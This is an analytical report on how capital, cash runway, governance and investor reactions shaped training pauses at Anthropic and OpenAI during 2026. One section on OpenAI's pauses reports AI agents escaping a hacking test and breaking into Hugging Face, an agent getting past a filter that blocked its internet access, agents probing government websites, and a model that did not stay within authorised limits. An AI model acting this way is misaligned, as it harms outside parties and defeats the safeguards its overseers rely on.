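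The memo is unusually direct evidence that a developer's chief executive thought money limited its pace. The need for capital also changed what the company was willing to do. But Anthropic may have overestimated how much it needed this particular money. The Qatar Investment Authority was one of many investors in the September 2025 round, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025) reported that Anthropic had first sought only $5 billion and raised its target because demand was strong. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, helped lead the February 2026 round, but three months later American firms led a round more than twice as large. Amodei could not have known in July 2025 that investors elsewhere would put in so much.

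### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards its models need. In the first version, from September 2023, the company promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. A 2024 revision allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor developed an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the promise to pause. Under that version, Anthropic would consider delaying development if it had a significant lead over competitors and saw a serious risk of catastrophe. It also committed to publishing safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

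Anthropic said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous, that governments had done little, and that one company could not implement the strictest security measures alone. Kaplan told TIME that stopping would help nobody if competitors were pressing ahead. He denied that the company had given in to commercial pressure.

Critics thought Anthropic was dropping a promise just as it became expensive to keep. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had announced its $30 billion round, at a valuation based on expectations of very fast growth. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worried instead that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm.

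The timing doesn't show whether money was the reason for the policy change. A company trying to please investors would more likely change its policy before a funding round than after it, and the new $30 billion made a pause easier to afford. But Anthropic went back to investors within three months, and a promise to stop training could have lowered the price they were willing to pay.

Kaplan's explanation is about rivals, and unlimited money would not remove his objection, so capital was not the constraint by the definition used earlier. The new condition about having a lead makes this less clear, because a lead costs money. With unlimited funds, Anthropic might have bought enough computing power to get well ahead, and its own policy would then have given it a reason to delay.

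According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic wrote in the amended S-1 that it was considering another revision to the policy, which would commit the company to keeping people involved in AI development even if it could automate the work fully.

### Large losses and plenty of cash

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of it came mainly from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's valuation rises, the notes become more valuable, and Anthropic must record the increase as a loss under accounting rules, although it pays out no cash. The operating loss, which excludes this effect, was $693 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

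Zvi Mowshowitz, in his reading of the S-1, puts Anthropic's cash flow for the half-year at positive $3.9 billion and considers the company profitable for the purposes that matter most. He also quotes a calculation by the research firm SemiAnalysis that subtracts the money Anthropic still holds from the money it has raised. The difference, $9.4 billion, is the net outside money Anthropic had used in more than five years. It could do this because customers paid for much of its growth and most of its large computing bills had not yet come due.

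Anthropic booked nearly $4.6 billion of revenue in 2025, according to a leaked draft of the S-1 reported in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The $9–10 billion Amodei gave for that year in his interview with Patel was evidently a run rate, meaning recent revenue multiplied up to a full year. The $380 billion valuation of February 2026 was therefore about 83 times the previous year's booked revenue, so investors were relying even more on future sales than the run rate suggested.

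Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third, but its operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports the company's two main explanations: it bought $5 billion of short-term computing at much higher prices than under its long contracts, and it recorded a $2 billion charge, which required no cash that quarter, for a donation programme. Its cash and short-term investments barely changed, at $131.9 billion on 30 September.

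Most of Anthropic's computing goes to developing models, so a pause in training could free a lot of capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving paying customers, who paid it $16.3 billion. Existing models therefore earn far more than they cost to run, as in Amodei's hypothetical example. Anthropic also wrote that customers consistently wanted more computing than it could supply, so it could probably sell some of the freed capacity.

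### Why estimates of the commitments differ

Estimates of Anthropic's total compute commitments ranged from about $417 billion to $895 billion within six weeks, mainly because they counted different contracts.

| Total ($ billion) | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 417 | Yeni Şafak | Rent for chips and servers, agreed since late 2025, that Anthropic owes whatever happens to its business |
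| About 450 | The Wall Street Journal | Cloud agreements in a draft S-1, most of them non-cancellable |
| At least 518 | Reuters | Planned infrastructure spending in an earlier draft, including some that Anthropic could cancel |
| 782–807 | Tom's Hardware | Every deal named in the October S-1, including estimates and maximum amounts |
| 895 | Anthropic | All purchase commitments and leases signed by the amended filing, without deals that have no fixed price |

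The first three figures are closer than they look. Reuters said about 80% of its $518 billion total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. That is about $414 billion, almost the same as the $417 billion in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The Wall Street Journal's total was for cloud contracts, so it probably leaves out Anthropic's $161 billion of equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom.

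The contracts with a stated price in the October S-1 add up to $637 billion. Tom's Hardware reached its higher range by including $125–150 billion of future spending on Google's chips and at least $20 billion on AMD's, though neither deal has a fixed price. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) explains that Anthropic's own total of $895 billion leaves both out, so adding them would bring it to more than $1.04 trillion. Even without them, Anthropic's total is about $258 billion higher than the $637 billion. Growth in Anthropic's commitment to Google accounts for more than $6 billion of that difference, and the rest may come from newly signed contracts, interest on leases, and deals that the October S-1 mentioned without describing.

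Some of Anthropic's contracts are much harder to end than others, so no single total shows how easily it could reduce its spending. It owes Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $431 billion or more, and can leave these contracts only if the supplier fails badly. It also has a contract with SpaceX's AI business for up to $120.5 billion, which either side can end with 90 days' notice from early 2027. Anthropic could end this contract if demand fell, but SpaceX, which owns a rival laboratory, could also take the computing away.

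The timing of the payments matters more for a pause than their total. CNN Chile reports that $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. If the rest is spread evenly, the average monthly bill rises from $5.8 billion in the first year to $9.7 billion afterwards.

### How long Anthropic's cash would last

The runway formula from the first section roughly estimates what different slowdowns would cost. Four inputs come from the amended filing, directly or by subtraction: $131.9 billion in starting cash and short-term investments, $17.0 billion of revenue a quarter, $69.8 billion of contracted payments in the first year, and $5.7 billion a quarter of costs other than computing, excluding the $2 billion donation charge.

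Everything else is an assumption made for illustration and not a forecast by Anthropic:

- Payments fall evenly through the year, and Anthropic buys no computing beyond its contracts.
- Other costs stay at their third-quarter level, and all of them are paid in cash.
- Anthropic earns no interest, raises no new money and receives nothing from its stock market listing.
- In the normal case, monthly revenue starts at the third-quarter average and rises by $0.6 billion every month, as it did between the second and third quarters.
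- A six-week delay stops revenue growth at once for six weeks, after which growth resumes at the same rate.
- In the year without new models, revenue stays flat. In the worst case, it falls by 30% at the start and stays there.

| Case | Revenue over 12 months ($ billion) | Spending over 12 months ($ billion) | Cash after 12 months ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 107.6 | 92.6 | 146.9 |
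| Six-week delay | 98.0 | 92.6 | 137.3 |
| A year without new models, flat revenue | 68.0 | 92.6 | 107.3 |
| A year with revenue down by 30% | 47.6 | 92.6 | 86.9 |

In this calculation, a six-week delay, the length Anthropic announced in November, costs the company $9.6 billion over the year, but it still ends the year with more cash than it had at the start. The actual cost is probably lower, because delaying pretraining does not affect sales until months later and Anthropic could use some of the idle chips to replace expensive short-term computing.

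Anthropic has enough cash to pay its bills for about 15 months with no revenue at all, so even a year without new models would not exhaust it. The hypothetical developer in the first section ran out of money after a six-month pause, but Anthropic has much more cash relative to the bills it must pay in the coming year.

The second year is harder. If payments rose to $9.7 billion a month, the cash would run out around April 2029 if revenue stayed flat, or around September 2028 if it stayed 30% lower. Ending the SpaceX contract could save about $3.1 billion a month for the rest of its term, roughly half the monthly deficit with flat revenue. Without such savings, Anthropic would need about $139 billion of revenue a year to cover its bills, twice its annualized third-quarter revenue, even if its other costs never grew. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*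 reports that the valuation Anthropic's owners hoped for rested on forecast revenue of $190–200 billion in 2028. If that forecast is right, Anthropic could absorb some shortfall in revenue, but not several years without growth.

Assuming flat revenue may also be too optimistic for a year without new models. According to Yeni Şafak, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Those customers would not all leave if new models stopped arriving, since many switch to the latest version because it is better, but they could leave quickly. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers have no long-term contract.

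Borrowing might make Anthropic's cash last longer, although lenders would probably charge more during a long halt. Anthropic's only reported debt was $6.2 billion of convertible notes held by Amazon. Galaxus' *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) reports that the investment firm Blackstone expects rating agencies to put Anthropic just below the investment-grade rating that many cautious lenders require. Anthropic warned that slow growth could strain its cash and increase the risk of default under its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

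### Who could order or block a pause

As chief executive, Amodei can delay a training run, but the board can overrule or dismiss him. Control over a pause therefore depends largely on who chooses the board. Anthropic divides that power between its founders and an independent trust.

The founders' power comes from a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. All seven co-founders belong to Founder LLC, which holds the share, and they decide by majority how to vote. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined. The Class F share keeps its 50.1% however many shares Anthropic sells, whereas Zuckerberg's share of the votes at Meta falls slightly whenever Meta sells more voting stock.

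Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the board's directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that it cannot directly dismiss Amodei, the CEO. Its right to choose directors also doesn't let it order a pause, so trustees who wanted one would have to appoint directors who agreed with them.

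| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Delay training or a release | The board can dismiss him |
| Board | Overrule or replace the chief executive | The trust can replace most directors |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Choose a majority of the board | Founders and employees together can overrule it |
| Founders | Decide ordinary shareholder votes and elect the other directors | They cannot replace the trust's directors in an ordinary vote |
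| Public shareholders | Sell their shares, or sue in limited cases | They hold less than half the votes |
| Amazon and Google | Put pressure on Anthropic as suppliers | Their shares have no general voting rights |

Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain special matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over after that. He also thinks the trust looks competent at governance but not designed for AI safety. If he is right, a pause against the founders' wishes would be very hard to sustain. Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in 2023 suggests another difficulty, since the trustees could appoint a board that wanted to stop a training run and employees could leave in response.

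A pause that the founders supported would face few legal obstacles. Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns with other interests. Delaware law protects directors who do this carefully and without a conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would approve their decision. Shareholders can sue if they think the directors failed to weigh these interests, but in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Many large funds could meet that requirement, but winning would be much harder.

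Anthropic's public benefit status allows it to pause at shareholders' expense but does not require it to. The company warned investors that its mission might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if this hurt shareholders in the near term. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of this. After this warning, investors cannot easily claim that a delay surprised them, but they can still sell their shares.

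The founders also have money at stake. Each holds about 240 million shares, though they have pledged to give 80% of their holdings to charity. The pledge reduces their personal incentive to protect the share price, but the remaining 20% would still be worth billions of dollars at the valuations under discussion.

### Slowing down alone

The founders have the cash and votes to slow Anthropic down, but in the S-1 the company does not promise to do so alone. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic accepts outside evaluators inside the company but makes any wider slowdown depend on the rest of the industry. Anthropic's research institute had taken a similar position in June, arguing that a coordinated slowdown would work better than one company's pause because competitors could move ahead, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic warns investors AI could threaten humanity in its IPO prospectus*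 (2026).

In the risk factors, the part of an S-1 where a company lists what could harm its business, Anthropic wrote that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals, Yeni Şafak reports. Mowshowitz finds a stronger claim elsewhere in the S-1, that Anthropic's main plan is to use its models to build better models and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. He considers this close to a plan for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly develop their own successors. Slowing that work for safety would therefore delay what Anthropic says its survival depends on.

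This fear of rivals is partly a fear of losing money. Dagens PS reports that Anthropic told investors new models drive customers' use of its services and therefore its revenue, and described a continuous, overlapping series of launches as part of its business. Ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. It explained that his call was mainly about future models able to automate AI research completely, for which current safety measures would not be enough. That distinction may be sensible, but it also lets Anthropic keep selling better models while arguing for restraint later.

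Risk factors are weak evidence of what managers intend, because lawyers include almost anything that could later lead to a lawsuit. Jay Ritter, a specialist in stock market listings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic may act less rigidly than its wording suggests, since The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company also disclosed in the S-1 that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns.

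In the draft that Reuters saw, Anthropic called safety work resource-intensive and said it had to divide limited funds between computing, expensive staff and safety. But Anthropic has $132 billion available, so cash is unlikely to be the immediate limit on that work. Computing is scarcer. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. Anthropic could increase that share without raising more money, but it would have less computing left for building the next model.

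## OpenAI in 2026: training pauses, a postponed listing and a smaller funding round

In autumn 2026 Anthropic had enough cash to delay a training run without raising more money. OpenAI was in a weaker position. It lost more than $10 billion from operations in each of the second and third quarters, and it was seeking new investors while it halted some of its training and withheld a new model. If investors punish developers for slowing down, the effect should be visible in OpenAI's fundraising.

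### What OpenAI stopped

In July, about 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then halted two kinds of reinforcement learning. For two weeks, it paused the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported on 18 August. It also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). The company kept selling its existing products throughout, and began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

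The next pause was shorter but covered more. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter that should have blocked its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then, according to the Press Trust of India, paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference with tool use means running a model that can act through other software, such as a web browser, so the pause also limited how OpenAI's own staff could use the models. The Associated Press instead linked the decision to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. The pause ended on 1 October, eleven days after the chatbot incident.

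OpenAI had also planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the release indefinitely because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

None of this visibly hurt sales. Revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, which included the August pause and most of the September one. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the rise to demand for the company's more recent models and its business products. Any sales lost to the training pauses would come later. OpenAI expected revenue of almost $13 billion in the fourth quarter, up about 30%. The missing model may explain part of the slower growth, though OpenAI has not published a breakdown. The company still raised its full-year revenue forecast by about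 16%, to $35 billion, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026).

The pauses did not save much money either. In February OpenAI expected to burn $25 billion of cash in 2026, but by December it expected to burn $45 billion. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reported that spending had sped up in the second half of the year, when all three slowdowns took place. Most of the cash went to long-term computing contracts and hardware projects, including OpenAI's own chip and a consumer device. Pausing training for a few weeks does little to reduce those costs.

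### Why Altman postponed the listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June, which lets the regulator begin its review before the company publishes its accounts. On 12 September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. He told Fortune's editor that, with everything happening in AI safety, this would be an "ill-advised moment" (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him saying that OpenAI had "a lot of stuff to do" first, including working out what safety and alignment would require. In the same interview, he called it unacceptable to take something like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety*).

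Altman also said that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously good for its business or its shareholders, according to Exame's *Altman diz que IPO da OpenAI em 2026 seria "imprudente"* (2026). He gave this as one reason the company had put up with its complicated structure for so long.

Because the nonprofit appoints OpenAI's directors, shareholders can't use their votes to block a pause. But after a listing, OpenAI would have to explain every pause in its quarterly results, and public investors could sell their shares. By postponing the listing, Altman avoided that pressure while he expected to slow down again. He told Fortune that OpenAI had discussed pausing as its models reached new levels of capability.

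Safety was probably not OpenAI's only reason for postponing its listing. The New York Times had reported in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI was leaning towards a listing in 2027. One consideration was SpaceX's share price, which had risen after its IPO and then dropped sharply. Listing would also have required OpenAI to publish its losses just as Anthropic was publishing much better figures. Altman did not give this as a reason, but the comparison became a problem for OpenAI anyway once investors had seen both companies' results.

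The postponement suggests that OpenAI did not urgently need money. It had more than $100 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of September, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026), so it could put off what might have been its largest fundraising, a choice that a company a few months from running out of cash would not have had. Postponing did put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because it had to rely on private investors while Anthropic raised more than $100 billion from public ones in its November IPO.

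### A round that shrank by half

OpenAI had set a record for private fundraising six months earlier. In March it closed a round with $122 billion of commitments, more than the $110 billion it had sought, at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. Amazon promised $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. But $35 billion of Amazon's money depended on future conditions, as Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* reports. Press reports in February suggested that those conditions might include a stock market listing or the achievement of AGI. If they did, postponing the IPO also delayed that $35 billion, which was more than OpenAI's entire next round.

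The timeline sets OpenAI's slowdowns beside its attempts to raise money.

| Date in 2026 | Slowing down | Raising money |
|---|---|---|
| March | | $122 billion committed at a valuation of $852 billion |
| June | | Confidential filing for an IPO |
| August | Pause in some reinforcement learning; largest run on hold until 28 August | |
| 12 September | Altman supports a slower pace for the industry | Altman rules out an IPO in 2026 |
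| Second half of September | Pause in training and some internal use from 20 September; GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | OpenAI seeks at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion |
| Late October | | Target cut to about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion |
| 6 November | | About $11 billion received |
| 12 November | | Reported total of $15 billion |
| 2 December | | Round still open |

Reports differ on the opening valuation. The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* described early talks in September at $1.2 trillion or more. Bloomberg later reported $1.4 trillion, and two investors quoted in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) recalled $1.5 trillion. The reduced fundraising target is also uncertain. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) gives $15–20 billion, while most other reports say up to $20 billion.

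Coatue Management, T. Rowe Price, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX contributed to the first $11 billion. OpenAI also worked with banks to sell shares to wealthy individuals and small investors. The round has no final total yet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* cited CNBC's figure of $15 billion on 12 November, and DonanımHaber's *Tahminin yüzde 80 üzerinde* (2026) still reported about $15 billion in early December. By then OpenAI had given investors more time to join, and Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) described demand as weaker than expected. OpenAI's earlier rounds since the launch of ChatGPT had usually exceeded their targets.

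The lower valuation alone dilutes existing owners only slightly more. Raising $20 billion at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion means selling about 1.6% of the company, compared with 1.4% at $1.4 trillion. The new price is still 47% above the one in March. The round was smaller than planned partly by OpenAI's choice. At March's valuation of $852 billion, it could have raised the full $30 billion by selling 3.4% of its shares, and investors who had paid that price eight months earlier would probably have paid it again. OpenAI accepted less money to keep a higher valuation, which suggests it did not badly need the rest.

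SoftBank, which has invested about $65 billion in OpenAI, pays for much of its stake with borrowed money. In March it borrowed $40 billion, unsecured and due within about a year, largely to invest in OpenAI. TechCrunch read the loan's short term as a sign that the lenders expected OpenAI to list in 2026. After the postponement, SoftBank could not count on selling listed OpenAI shares to repay the loan on time. OpenAI's access to capital therefore depends partly on whether banks will keep lending to SoftBank.

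### How long OpenAI's money would last

There are two published figures for OpenAI's third-quarter loss. Jin, in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, gives an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. Interfax-Ukraine notes that this excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay. Including it gives the $13.5 billion that the Financial Times reported. Paying staff in shares uses no cash, so the lower figure is a better guide to how much outside money OpenAI needs for its operations.

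Cash burn is the amount by which a company's cash falls before it raises new money, and is roughly equal to negative free cash flow. OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025. It expects to burn $40 billion in 2027, after $45 billion in 2026, even though it forecasts that revenue will triple to $105 billion. In July it showed investors a projection of $278 billion of negative free cash flow from 2026 to 2030. If that total still holds, OpenAI would burn $193 billion from 2028 to 2030, or about $64 billion a year. It would have about $60 billion left at the end of 2027 and, at that rate, would run out towards the end of 2028. It would need another $133 billion or so by the end of 2030, more than it raised in its record round.

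OpenAI's need for capital grows because of its computing contracts. Earlier in the year it expected them to cost about $750 billion through 2030. Its total cash spending, estimated by adding cash burn to revenue, is about $80 billion for 2026 and $145 billion for 2027. Even if all of that went to these contracts, OpenAI would still have to pay $525 billion from 2028 through 2030, an average of $175 billion a year.

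OpenAI has much less room to absorb a delay than Anthropic under the twelve-month test used in the previous section. The calculation assumes that the $15 billion raised in November roughly covers the fourth quarter's cash burn, so OpenAI starts 2027 with $100 billion. Spending stays at the planned $145 billion in every case. Revenue starts at the rate expected for late 2026 and rises by the same amount each month, so it totals $105 billion for the year if there is no delay. As before, a six-week delay stops revenue growth immediately, and OpenAI raises no new money.

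| Case | OpenAI's revenue over 12 months ($ billion) | OpenAI's cash after 12 months ($ billion) | Anthropic's cash after 12 months ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 105.0 | 60.0 | 146.9 |
| Six-week delay | 92.2 | 47.2 | 137.3 |
| A year without new models, flat revenue | 52.0 | 7.0 | 107.3 |
| A year with revenue down by 30% | 36.4 | −8.6 | 86.9 |

OpenAI can afford another pause of a few weeks. A six-week delay would cost it $12.8 billion in this calculation, slightly less than it has raised in the current round. A year without new models would use up nearly all its cash, and if sales also fell, it would need rescue funding before the year ended.

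These results assume that OpenAI cannot cut any planned spending, which is too pessimistic. Some of the $145 billion is for serving customers it would not gain if sales stopped growing. If it could hold spending at roughly its late-2026 rate, about $107 billion a year, flat revenue would leave it with $45 billion instead of $7 billion. How close it could get to that rate depends on which computing contracts it can delay or cancel. OpenAI has not filed a public S-1, so outsiders cannot check this as they can for Anthropic.

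Borrowing could cover a temporary gap, but it would be expensive. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, Dina reports, and lenders usually charge unrated companies more. In March it had an unused credit line of about $4.7 billion, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI closes USD 122 billion funding round at USD 852 billion valuation*. That would last a little over a month at the current rate of cash burn.

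### Why investors held back

The timing suggests that the pauses did not cause the shortfall. OpenAI had already completed its August pause when it went to investors, and it was asking for $1.4 trillion while the September pause was under way. It cut its target only in late October, several weeks after training had resumed. Investors reportedly complained about losses and price. Xataka's *OpenAI va camino de gastar 45.000 millones de dólares este año* (2026) reports doubts that the valuation was justified when the company spent so much each month. The pauses may still have had some effect, since an investor who expected more of them might have put in less without saying why.

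A general fall in AI shares explains OpenAI's lower price better than its training pauses do. Shares in Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia fell in October as investors worried about the cost of data centres and whether they would pay for themselves. Investors also cut their estimate of Anthropic's value before its IPO by 25%, from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. OpenAI lowered its asking price by only 11%, from $1.4 trillion. If investors had singled out OpenAI for its pauses, its valuation should have fallen further than Anthropic's, unless OpenAI kept its price up by accepting less money.

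Worry about infrastructure spending contributed heavily to the fall in AI shares, so the two are hard to count as separate causes. The worry also applies directly to OpenAI, which expected to exceed its own cash forecast by 80%. An investor who fears that AI companies are building too much has far more reason to object to $750 billion of computing contracts than to a pause in training.

OpenAI cut its target before the midterm elections on 3 November, so the vote came too late to explain the reduction. NDTV Profit carried a Bloomberg report that investors feared new obstacles to building data centres after the vote, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* links to a report that the Democrats' victory set off a global fall in technology shares. The elections may have discouraged investors who had not yet committed, since the reported total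 rose by only $4 billion in the week after the first payment and then stopped. Some investors may also have sold earlier because they expected the result.

These market-wide causes don't explain why Anthropic could raise more than $100 billion in the same month that OpenAI struggled to reach $20 billion. Investors had money for AI but preferred to put it elsewhere. Anthropic had 70% more revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter, and its operating loss was about a twenty-fourth of OpenAI's on the same measure. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that they "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another" in value. Anthropic's shares were also easy to sell after its listing, whereas OpenAI's new investors would have to wait for an IPO in the first half of 2027.

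The postponed listing gave private investors another reason to hold back. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless the mood improved quickly. Anyone who believed that could expect to buy the same shares more cheaply a few months later. To the extent that Altman postponed the listing for safety reasons, the delay is the most plausible way that caution made it harder for OpenAI to raise money. It closed off public investors and weakened the company's case to private ones, even if the training pauses themselves did little harm.

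### Whether calls to slow down made money dearer

On 14 September, the first day of trading after Amodei called for a slower pace and Altman agreed, AI shares fell. Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* reported these changes:

| Company | Change on 14 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | −3% |
| AMD | −4% |
| Intel | −6% |
| SoftBank | −11% |

The chipmakers would lose sales if developers trained fewer or smaller models, so their fall fits the explanation in the headline. SoftBank's 11% fall is harder to interpret, because Altman had also ruled out an OpenAI listing in that weekend's interview. SoftBank holds tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI shares and has a large loan to repay, so that news alone might explain much of the fall. An Anthropic researcher's resignation over the risk of human extinction had also alarmed the public a few days earlier.

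Analysts doubted that the calls would change much. Joel Brookhart of SemiAnalysis expected no "material slowdown", since current models could keep serving customers while training paused. Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson did not think investors would necessarily dislike the calls, because no company was offering to cancel its IPO, stop using more computing or stop training models (Randall (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*). Altman had, however, just postponed OpenAI's IPO until the following year, though he had not cancelled it.

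Luria also suspected that the leading laboratories wanted to shape regulation to keep out competitors. If investors agreed with him, a call for restraint could make it cheaper for OpenAI and Anthropic to raise money while lowering the value of companies that sell chips. OpenAI's behaviour is consistent with this, since within about two weeks of the sell-off it was asking for a valuation at least 64% higher than in March. Investors might not pay that price, but OpenAI evidently did not expect them to penalise it for having called for a slowdown.

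The calls could still raise OpenAI's costs indirectly. SoftBank borrows to invest in OpenAI, and lenders may ask for a higher interest rate or more collateral when its shares drop. A lasting slowdown in chip purchases would also weaken one of Nvidia's reasons for investing. But a one-day fall of 3% is far too small to have that effect on Nvidia, and SoftBank still took part in OpenAI's November round.

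Investors may fear government restrictions more than company promises. OpenAI can resume training whenever it chooses, as it did twice within six weeks, but it cannot build a data centre without state and local permission. That would help explain why a change of power in Congress reportedly set off a worldwide fall in technology shares, while OpenAI could halt much of its most advanced work in September and still begin a funding round.

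## Anthropic's six-week training delay and the response of its shareholders

Anthropic announced a delay to its next model on 30 November 2026, eleven days after listing on the Nasdaq, and its shares closed 15.9% higher that day. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether a listed developer can slow down and keep its investors. OpenAI was private when it paused some of its training, so there was no share price from which to judge investors' reaction. But Anthropic's shares were newly listed and very volatile, and investors had other news about the company to consider that day.

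### The listing and its price

Anthropic proposed an IPO price of $70–78 a share and then sold at $83, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) puts the resulting valuation at $1.5 trillion, more than 50% higher than in May. An analyst quoted in The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) said that investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available. About half of the institutions that applied received no shares, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026).

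Most reports give the proceeds as $81 billion, which leaves out the extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that they had bought all of them:

980 million × $83 = $81.3 billion
1,127 million × $83 = $93.5 billion

Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately, mainly to its suppliers, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, which brought the total raised to about $119.5 billion before fees. The Irish Times put Anthropic's cash after the listing at about $230 billion, not counting the underwriters' extra $12.2 billion.

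The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Press reports valued the company at $2 trillion that morning and at about $1.3 trillion soon afterwards. Most of that apparent drop comes from two ways of counting shares. The higher figure is fully diluted, so it includes shares Anthropic may still have to issue, for instance to employees. At the first day's closing price, The National gives a value of $1.75 trillion fully diluted and $1.27 trillion for existing shares only. Market values from here on count only existing shares.

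The share price did fall sharply in the following days, to below $83 on 24 November and as low as $73.85 the next day, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. By 27 November it had recovered to $91.88.

### What Anthropic delayed and what continued

Amodei announced the following Monday, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, he said that no security incident had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

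Anthropic planned to use the delay to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. More than 100 technical employees were to move from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety and security work, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

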